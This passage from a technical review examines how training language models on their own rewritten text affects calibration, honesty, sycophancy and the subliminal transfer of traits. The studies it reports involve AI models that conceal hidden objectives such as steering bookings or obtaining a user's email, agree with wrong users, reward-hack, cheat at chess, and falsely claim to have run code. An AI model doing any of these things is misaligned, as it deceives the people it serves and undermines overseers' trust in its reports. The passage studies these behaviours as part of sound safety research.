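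For example, one AIME24 problem is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the rows, read as numbers, add up to 999 and the columns to 99. The SDPO-trained model correctly derived that each column's digits must add up to 9 and the top row's digits to 8. It then dropped the second condition, counted 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 arrangements, confirmed that the problem's sample grid fitted and stopped. The GRPO-trained model kept both conditions, tried several more grids and reached the correct answer, 45.

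In chemistry, by contrast, SDPO made answers both shorter and more accurate. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on chemistry questions to 80.6%, compared with 74.5% for GRPO. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between chemistry and maths to the variety of questions. The chemistry set contains six types of question, all of which appear in the test, while the maths set has 14,000 distinct problems and the tests use others. A model rarely needs to change its approach on familiar types of question, so it can answer them without expressing doubt.

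A test of this used between 1 and 512 maths problems for training. With up to 128, SDPO learned the training problems quickly, and its answers became up to eight times shorter. At 512, it began to fall behind GRPO even on the training problems. The harm on unseen problems was worst when the training set was smallest, so fast learning on a narrow dataset is not evidence that the harm is smaller.

When the prompt told the model to include as much uncertainty as possible, its answers with the solution in view contained 31 doubt words, up from 9 but still far below the original 183. Self-distillation with that prompt still lowered the AIME24 score substantially. A developer who tells a rewriter to "sound less certain" would probably get a few hedges unrelated to where the model would struggle.

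None of these experiments measured calibration error. The loss of hedging and the fall in accuracy would produce overconfidence if the model's stated confidence stayed the same, but Kim and colleagues didn't ask the model how confident it was. Entropy didn't always fall noticeably. For Qwen3-8B with its long reasoning switched off, it was 0.100 before SDPO and 0.099 after.

### Teaching the model to state what its activations show

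A model's internal activations may contain better information about whether its answer will be correct than its stated confidence does. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a reasoning model's answer will be correct, using the model's activations just before it writes the answer. On four sets of factual questions, the probe's calibration error was 5 to 38 times lower than that of the model's stated confidence.

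They then put this information into the training text. The model answered trivia questions without a reference, the probe scored each answer, and a program replaced the stated confidence with the score. In one example, Qwen3-14B wrongly named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture (it was Glasgow) and gave its confidence as 85. The program left the wrong answer in place and changed the 85 to 66. Another model rejected answers whose wording clashed with the new number, such as "definitely true" beside a confidence of 35. Xi and colleagues then fine-tuned the pretrained model from the same family on 10,000 of these answers.

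In the table, "other questions" averages three question sets that weren't used in training.

| Confidence in the training text | ECE, trivia | ECE, other questions | Accuracy, other questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training (original reasoning model) | 0.178 | 0.542 | 25.8 |
| As the model stated it | 0.159 | 0.522 | 28.1 |
| Measured success rate | 0.093 | 0.227 | 27.8 |
| Probe score for the answer | 0.024 | 0.113 | 27.9 |
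| Average probe score for the question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 28.0 |

The second row isolates the effect of self-generated text. The model wrote these answers without seeing a reference, so none of their confidence came from one, but training on them hardly improved calibration. The original model was already overconfident, and its answers passed that on, since familiar wording doesn't correct a model's confidence or its factual errors.

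Probe scores worked better than measured success rates, which is odd because the success rates estimated more accurately how often the model was right. Xi and colleagues suggest that the student can learn a probe score more easily because the score reflects something already present in the activations. A success rate also varies for reasons the activations don't capture, and the student can only memorize that variation question by question. In support of this, most of the advantage on new questions came from how the probe ranked the training answers, not from their exact scores.

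The probe has trouble telling a model's firmly held false beliefs from knowledge, which matters for truthfulness. On multiple-choice questions where the model picked the same wrong answer however the options were ordered, the probe gave that answer an average confidence of 0.67. The method has also worked only on questions with short, checkable answers. On a maths test, the probe could still rank answers, but its scores no longer matched the success rates.

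Reinforcement learning offers another route. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, gave a model that states confidence p a reward of 2p − p² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one. If its true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2qp − p²

which is highest when p = q. A model that is right three times in ten earns 0.09 on average by stating 0.3 and loses 0.27 by stating 0.9. On factual questions, this training cut calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. In a separate experiment, they rewarded the model for marking doubtful steps as it reasoned. The share of wrong answers that contained such a mark rose from 38% to 59%. Stated confidence and hedging can therefore be trained as separate skills, and a model could need both.

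Some calibration methods don't need correct answers. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) trains a model to state a confidence closer to the probability it gives when asked whether its answer is true. This reduced calibration error by 56% to 78% across four models.

### Human answers against rewrites

No published study appears to have compared the calibration of models trained on human answers with that of models trained on faithful rewrites of them. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the nearest result, which concerns accuracy. Fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the original answers to grade-school maths problems lowered its accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on answers sampled from the model raised it to 94.6%. If both models had stated the same confidence, the one trained on the original answers would have been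 11.5 points more overconfident. Training on text closer to the model's own could therefore improve calibration just by preventing a loss of accuracy, but this may not hold for rewrites, since the answers in this study were sampled from the model and not rewritten from the originals.

Most of the evidence on how a student picks up unjustified confidence from a teacher that has seen the answer comes from on-policy self-distillation, and it applies to offline self-rewriting only by analogy. Offline rewriting could be worse for calibration because a rewriter produces only the finished, correct version, which gives the student no examples of justified doubt. An on-policy teacher scores whatever the student wrote, so it could in principle favour lower confidence where the student made a mistake. Rewriting could also be less harmful because it normally happens only once. In on-policy training,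 the teacher may be updated to track the student as it grows more confident, and Kim and colleagues found that even slow updates to the teacher made the loss of hedging worse.

The experiment with 800 answers applies directly to rewriting, because the training text was fixed in advance and the model wrote it with the solution in view. It shows that training on a model's own wording can do serious harm when seeing the solution has removed its expressions of doubt. The rewrites may have been no worse than human solutions, though, since polished human solutions also contain few false starts.

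Human demonstrations and rewrites probably differ most in how familiar their wording is to the model. A model trained on human phrasing might learn the person's certainty as part of an unfamiliar style and express certainty as it did before elsewhere. A rewrite expresses the same certainty in the model's usual words, which might make it spread more easily to other questions. This is a guess, and the opposite could happen if familiar text changes the model so little that it keeps expressing doubt as it did before.

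For factual answers, the rewriter can address this by hedging only the claims the model is unsure of. It could write that Verrin "was a Belgian composer and cellist, probably born in the 1870s", which is more informative than the outright refusals that Recall Rewrite taught. The developer still has to test what the model can recall unaided to know which claims to hedge.

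## Honesty and the source of the mistakes a model is trained to admit

A model can state well-calibrated confidence in its answers and still misreport what it has done. One way to train for honest self-reports is to have a model make mistakes and then admit them. Researchers studying this method varied only whether the mistakes were the model's own or came from elsewhere, and the two kinds of mistake had very different effects. Their study is the closest available test of how a model's own text affects honesty.

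### Learning to err and then admit it

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, call the method self-report fine-tuning (SRFT). They collected 385 high-school-level questions, each with a correct and a false answer, and turned each question into two short dialogues. In one pair, the user asks for the term for cell death from injury or disease. The assistant gives the right term, "necrosis", in the first dialogue and the wrong one, "apoptosis", in the second. The user then asks whether the assistant was telling the truth, and the assistant answers yes in the first dialogue and no in the second.

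The loss covers both of the assistant's turns. If q is the question, a the first answer, f the follow-up question and s the self-report, then

loss = −log p(a | q) − log p(s | q, a, f)

The first term trains the model to answer falsely half the time on questions it can normally answer, and the second trains it to report honestly. Li and colleagues included the false answers so that the model would produce the mistakes it learned to admit. On 400 new questions of the same kind, the trained model, a version of GPT-4.1, gave false answers 39% of the time. When asked whether an answer was true, it was correct 96% of the time.

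The researchers then tested whether the model would admit to something more serious. In four tasks, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) gave the model a hidden objective alongside the user's request and told the model to keep it secret. In one task, the model booked travel for a group while favouring American Airlines, even though its flights cost far more. In another, it tutored a user while trying to obtain their email address. Some tasks ran to 150 turns, and the training data contained no examples involving hidden objectives.

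When asked directly afterwards, the untrained model always denied having a hidden objective. The trained model admitted it almost every time and almost never claimed to have one when it didn't, for an average F1 score of 0.98. Further questions recovered 28% to 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, compared with none from the untrained model. Questions about harm worked less well, with F1 scores of 0.32 and 0.55. The training changed only what the model reported, and it still carried out its hidden objectives about as often as before.

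In these tests, admitting the objective also means disobeying the instruction to keep it secret, so a model that had merely become less obedient would look more honest. On a separate test in which the user's request conflicted with the system prompt, training on false answers reduced obedience to the system prompt from 72% to 61%. Li and colleagues think this drop in obedience contributed to the admissions but probably doesn't explain them all.

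### Which admissions carry over

One variation left the first turn out of the loss. The model still saw false answers in the dialogue and learned to admit them, but it no longer learned to produce them. Detection of hidden objectives fell sharply on two of the four tasks, and questioning recovered no details on any of them. Performance partly returned when the training prompts for the false answers included an instruction to answer falsely.

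Li and colleagues suggest that learning to answer falsely also makes a model worse at admitting false answers, so training on the second turn, where the model admits the falsehood, has more to correct. When they trained a model only on the first turn, where it gives the false answer, its accuracy in reporting whether an answer was true fell from 99% to 72%. Correcting this may change the model enough to affect its behaviour in other settings.

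Another variation separated belief from truth by using expert-level questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. In one dataset, the self-reports were factually correct, so the assistant said that the answer GPT-4.1 believed was wrong and that the correct one was right. In the other, the self-reports matched GPT-4.1's belief and were therefore factually wrong. Training on the first dataset produced almost no honesty about hidden objectives, while training on the second restored much of it.

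A developer who corrects a model's self-reports against an encyclopedia could therefore end up training the model to say things it doesn't believe.

### Changing only where the mistakes came from

A model that answers falsely 39% of the time is not useful as an assistant. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to avoid this problem by using mistakes that the model already made.

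The researchers asked GPT-4.1 each question in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, ten times and kept the questions it answered correctly between 40% and 80% of the time. They used these questions to build two training sets, one with wrong answers GPT-4.1 had given and the other with "foreign" mistakes, which were options it had never chosen. Both sets had the same questions, dialogue format and phrasing, with two examples per question, and were used with the same training settings. The researchers built one such pair for multiple-choice answers and another for free-form answers.

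| Measure | Untrained | Own mistakes | Foreign mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on questions the original model had answered correctly (%) | 9 | 11 | 48 |
| Discrimination under pressure to conceal (percentage points) | About 5 | 5 | 48 |

The first row comes from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The post's summary gives the untrained model's error rate as essentially 0%, but its detailed results give 9%. The model had already answered these questions correctly, but a model can give different answers when asked twice, which may account for the 9%. The original recipe from *Spilling the Beans* produced a 43% error rate, so the damage wasn't limited to the new dataset.

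The gradient helps explain why foreign mistakes did so much more damage. Suppose GPT-4.1 answers a question correctly 60% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 40%. If half the training examples contain that wrong answer, training pushes its probability from 0.4 towards 0.5. If half contain an answer the model almost never gives, training has to raise that answer's probability from almost 0 to 0.5. The average push at the start is then five times as large, because the gap is about 0.5 instead of 0.1, and the model learns a mistake it rarely made before.

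The second row measures honesty. The researchers supplied an answer as if the model had written it, told the model to argue for it and conceal any mistake, and then asked whether the answer was true. Discrimination is the rate of confession when the answer was wrong minus the rate when it was right, so a model that confesses to everything scores zero. Without any pressure, all the models confessed reliably, including the untrained one. An instruction to defend the answer stopped the untrained model from confessing, but it didn't stop the two trained models. Those two differed only when told to conceal the mistake.

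The gap was wider on two of the hidden-objective tasks, the tutor seeking an email address and a tutor trying to get the user to visit a link. The model trained on foreign mistakes scored close to the maximum for admitting the objective when asked directly, and the others scored much lower. It was also the only one that reliably revealed the objective when asked open-ended questions.

These results come from one closed model and mostly from one random seed. The concealment test had only 100 questions. Chaurasia and colleagues used the free-form models for the factual test, so the factual and honesty results may not come from the same pair of models.

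### Two explanations that failed

Chaurasia and colleagues first suspected that GPT-4.1 believed its own mistakes. If so, training it to disown them would resemble training on the dataset whose self-reports matched the facts instead of the model's beliefs. That training had also failed to improve honesty more broadly.

They tested this with two sets of the model's own mistakes, on questions of matched difficulty. GPT-4.1 gave the wrong answer 13% of the time on average in one set and 65% in the other. If the problem were that the model believed its wrong answers, training on the first set should have worked better. Training on either set worked about equally well for detecting hidden objectives, and far worse than training on mistakes that weren't the model's own.

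This experiment is small, and the researchers must have used harder questions than in the main comparison or defined belief differently. A model that gives a wrong answer 65% of the time can be right at most 35% of the time, which is below the main comparison's 40% minimum.

The results don't fit the second explanation, that the model had learned a narrow habit of disowning whatever it had said. A model with that habit would reject its own wrong answers but accept foreign ones. Both trained models rejected 89% of foreign wrong answers. The model trained on its own mistakes rejected more of its own wrong answers (47%) than the model trained on foreign mistakes did (27%). It was better at admitting the mistakes it was likely to make, but this didn't extend to admitting a hidden objective.

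Chaurasia and colleagues now suspect that honesty transfers when the training reports agree with what the model believes. That fits the belief experiment in *Spilling the Beans*, but it's hard to reconcile with the results for weakly held mistakes. GPT-4.1 usually preferred another answer to those questions, yet training on admissions of the mistakes still didn't help. A belief of exactly zero might be special, but foreign answers always have a belief near zero, so these experiments can't separate the effect of having almost no belief in an answer from the effect of the answer being foreign.

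Perhaps training a model to give a wrong answer it would never choose itself is more like training it to lie. The model learns to say something it doesn't believe and then admit it, which is closer to admitting a concealed objective. A wrong answer that the model gives on its own, even only 13% of the time, is a bad guess. Neither study tested this idea.

Confessing in the concealment test requires the model to disobey the system prompt. Another possible explanation is therefore that training on foreign mistakes may have weakened the model's tendency to follow such instructions.

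### Two meanings of "on-policy"

The studies mostly describe the same training data in different terms, so their conclusions conflict less than they appear to. Li and colleagues conclude that honesty spreads when a model admits on-policy mistakes, and Chaurasia and colleagues conclude that it spreads when the mistakes are off-policy.

In the 2025 paper, a mistake is "on-policy" if the loss trains the model to produce it, wherever the text came from. In the 2026 post, only mistakes the model made before training are "on-policy", which is closer to the term's usual meaning.

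| Source of the wrong answer | Does the loss cover it? | Label in 2025 | Label in 2026 | Wider honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied from outside | Yes | On-policy | Off-policy | Strong |
| Supplied from outside | No | Off-policy | – | Weak |
| The model's own earlier mistake | Yes | – | On-policy | Weak |

Honesty generalized most broadly when the model learned to give a false answer that it wouldn't otherwise have given and then admit it, but this training also did the most damage to its factual answers. A developer can limit that damage by training a separate copy and using it only to answer questions about what the original model did. Li and colleagues tried this, and the copy still detected hidden objectives with an average F1 score of 0.90, although it recovered fewer details.

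The 2026 result suggests that self-rewriting may preserve a model's factual reliability but do little to make it more honest. In that study, the gentler training left the model's knowledge intact, but the model still hid its mistakes under pressure. The evidence is indirect, because the training text contained the model's own errors followed by admissions, whereas a rewritten demonstration paraphrases someone else's answer and usually contains no admission.

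### Whether a model's own text preserves its habits

If training on its own text changes a model less, the model's existing habits should survive, good or bad. Most of the evidence concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, had a model answer ordinary questions, then trained it to give the same answers when the user endorsed a wrong option. As in self-rewriting, the model writes the training text under one prompt and learns to produce it under another. Across four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this reduced sycophancy without lowering accuracy on a knowledge exam. Training on answers from an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, worked less well on both measures in nearly every case. The method relies on the model already answering well when the user hasn't endorsed a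 wrong option.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tried similar methods on models they had first trained to misbehave. Their sycophantic models confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems. On these models, Irpan and colleagues' method raised sycophancy by 10 points on average, though the results varied widely between runs. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models, since theirs often wrote sycophantic answers even to the neutral prompts.

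The researchers also ran a simpler test, in which each model wrote one answer to each prompt and then trained on all of its answers. Sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points, while reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, fell by 7.1 points. The researchers found that sycophantic answers followed a rigid template while reward hacking took many forms, which may be why self-training preserved sycophancy better.

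Sycophancy rose by 7.8 points when a model revised its own draft and trained on the revision. Of the methods tested, this is the closest to self-rewriting because the model sees an existing answer and writes a new version, although the draft is its own and not a person's. The effect may not apply to finished chat models, since sycophancy averaged over the methods rose by 19.8 points in Llama base models but fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned versions.

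Training a model on its own text can still make it more likely to comply with harmful requests. Before this training, the models almost never did so, scoring 0.003 on average on a test where higher scores mean more compliance. Afterwards the average was 0.113, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. In the Llama 2 tests, training on self-rewritten answers also lowered the rate of safe responses, though by less than training on the original answers did.

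### Traits that pass through a faithful paraphrase

Wording can also carry a trait that nobody can find by reading the text. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, even though the researchers had filtered out any reference to the trait. The student and teacher were copies of the same model, and the preference did not pass between models with different bases, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen.

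Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested whether a model can pass on a preference through paraphrases. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a certain animal and had it faithfully paraphrase 1,000 sentences about other subjects. They filtered out paraphrases that changed the meaning or contained words linked to the animal, then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the rest. When the animal was the dolphin, this copy chose it 19.1 points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a model with no such instruction. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles and only two or three points for elephants and wolves. The result for owls was not statistically significant.

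The student model picked up its teacher's preference even when the training sentences contradicted it. A teacher that preferred dolphins paraphrased statements such as one calling dolphins vicious bullies, and the student trained on the paraphrases still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often than the control. A checker found that fewer than 0.5% of the paraphrases softened or reversed the criticism.

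The control result is reassuring for ordinary self-rewriting. When GPT-4.1 nano paraphrased the hostile sentences without being told to love anything, training on the paraphrases barely changed how often the student chose dolphins (34.4%, against 31.8% before training) or eagles (13.5%, against 14.0%). A model rewriting under a neutral prompt has no added preference to pass on. The risk comes from a rewriter that differs from the model being trained, for instance because its prompt gives it a persona or because it is a later copy that has learned a bad habit.

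Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how this can happen. A prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the model's internal activations in a fairly consistent direction. They measured the shift as

v = average of [ activations with the trait prompt − activations with a neutral prompt ]

and found that training on the teacher's text produces a similar shift in the student. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of the preference. Different models represent the same concept in different directions, which would explain why the teacher and student generally need to share a base.

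The effect also depends on the training method and the prompt. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of a small LoRA adapter. One Qwen model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, close to the original 8.9%. Many rewriting experiments use LoRA, including the original ones on Llama 2, so a developer can't assume the effect is absent.

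Most of these tests concern harmless preferences, but Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, passed on a tendency to cheat. They steered a teacher model towards cheating at computer chess, then trained a student on number sequences the teacher generated. The student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. None of these studies passed on a dishonest habit through faithful paraphrases, but the proposed mechanism isn't limited to preferences for animals.

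Rewriting can also work in the other direction. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) found in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* that having the student reword another model's answers cut the transfer of an animal preference from 34% to 5%, but also removed much of the gain in maths.

### Self-reports that were true of someone else

Human answers often contain claims about the person who wrote them. Suppose the answer about Ada Verrin had read "I checked the parish register, and she was born in 1871." The person may well have checked, but a faithful rewrite such as "I've looked at the parish register, which gives 1871" keeps the claim and trains the model to describe research it never did.

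Models already make false claims about their own actions. In an example from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B said it had run some code when it hadn't, and repeated the claim when the user asked about it. The researchers trained the same model to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate "observer" role, using answers based on what the model had done. In the example, the observer correctly reported that no code had run.

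The observer's score is how often it gave a case of misbehaviour a higher probability than a normal case, where 0.5 is chance. It averaged 0.907 across five kinds of test, including sycophancy and lying under pressure. Training the assistant on general examples of honesty gave 0.864. Two larger models that were trained on the observer's data but did not share Qwen's parameters scored only 0.684 and 0.647. Accurate descriptions of Qwen were much more useful for training Qwen than other models, presumably because Qwen has access to information about itself that the others lack.

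A developer who rewrites demonstrations therefore has to check claims about the writer as well as claims about the world. Testing whether the model can recall Verrin's birth year wouldn't catch the sentence about the parish register, because a model that can recall the year would still be learning to say that it had looked it up.
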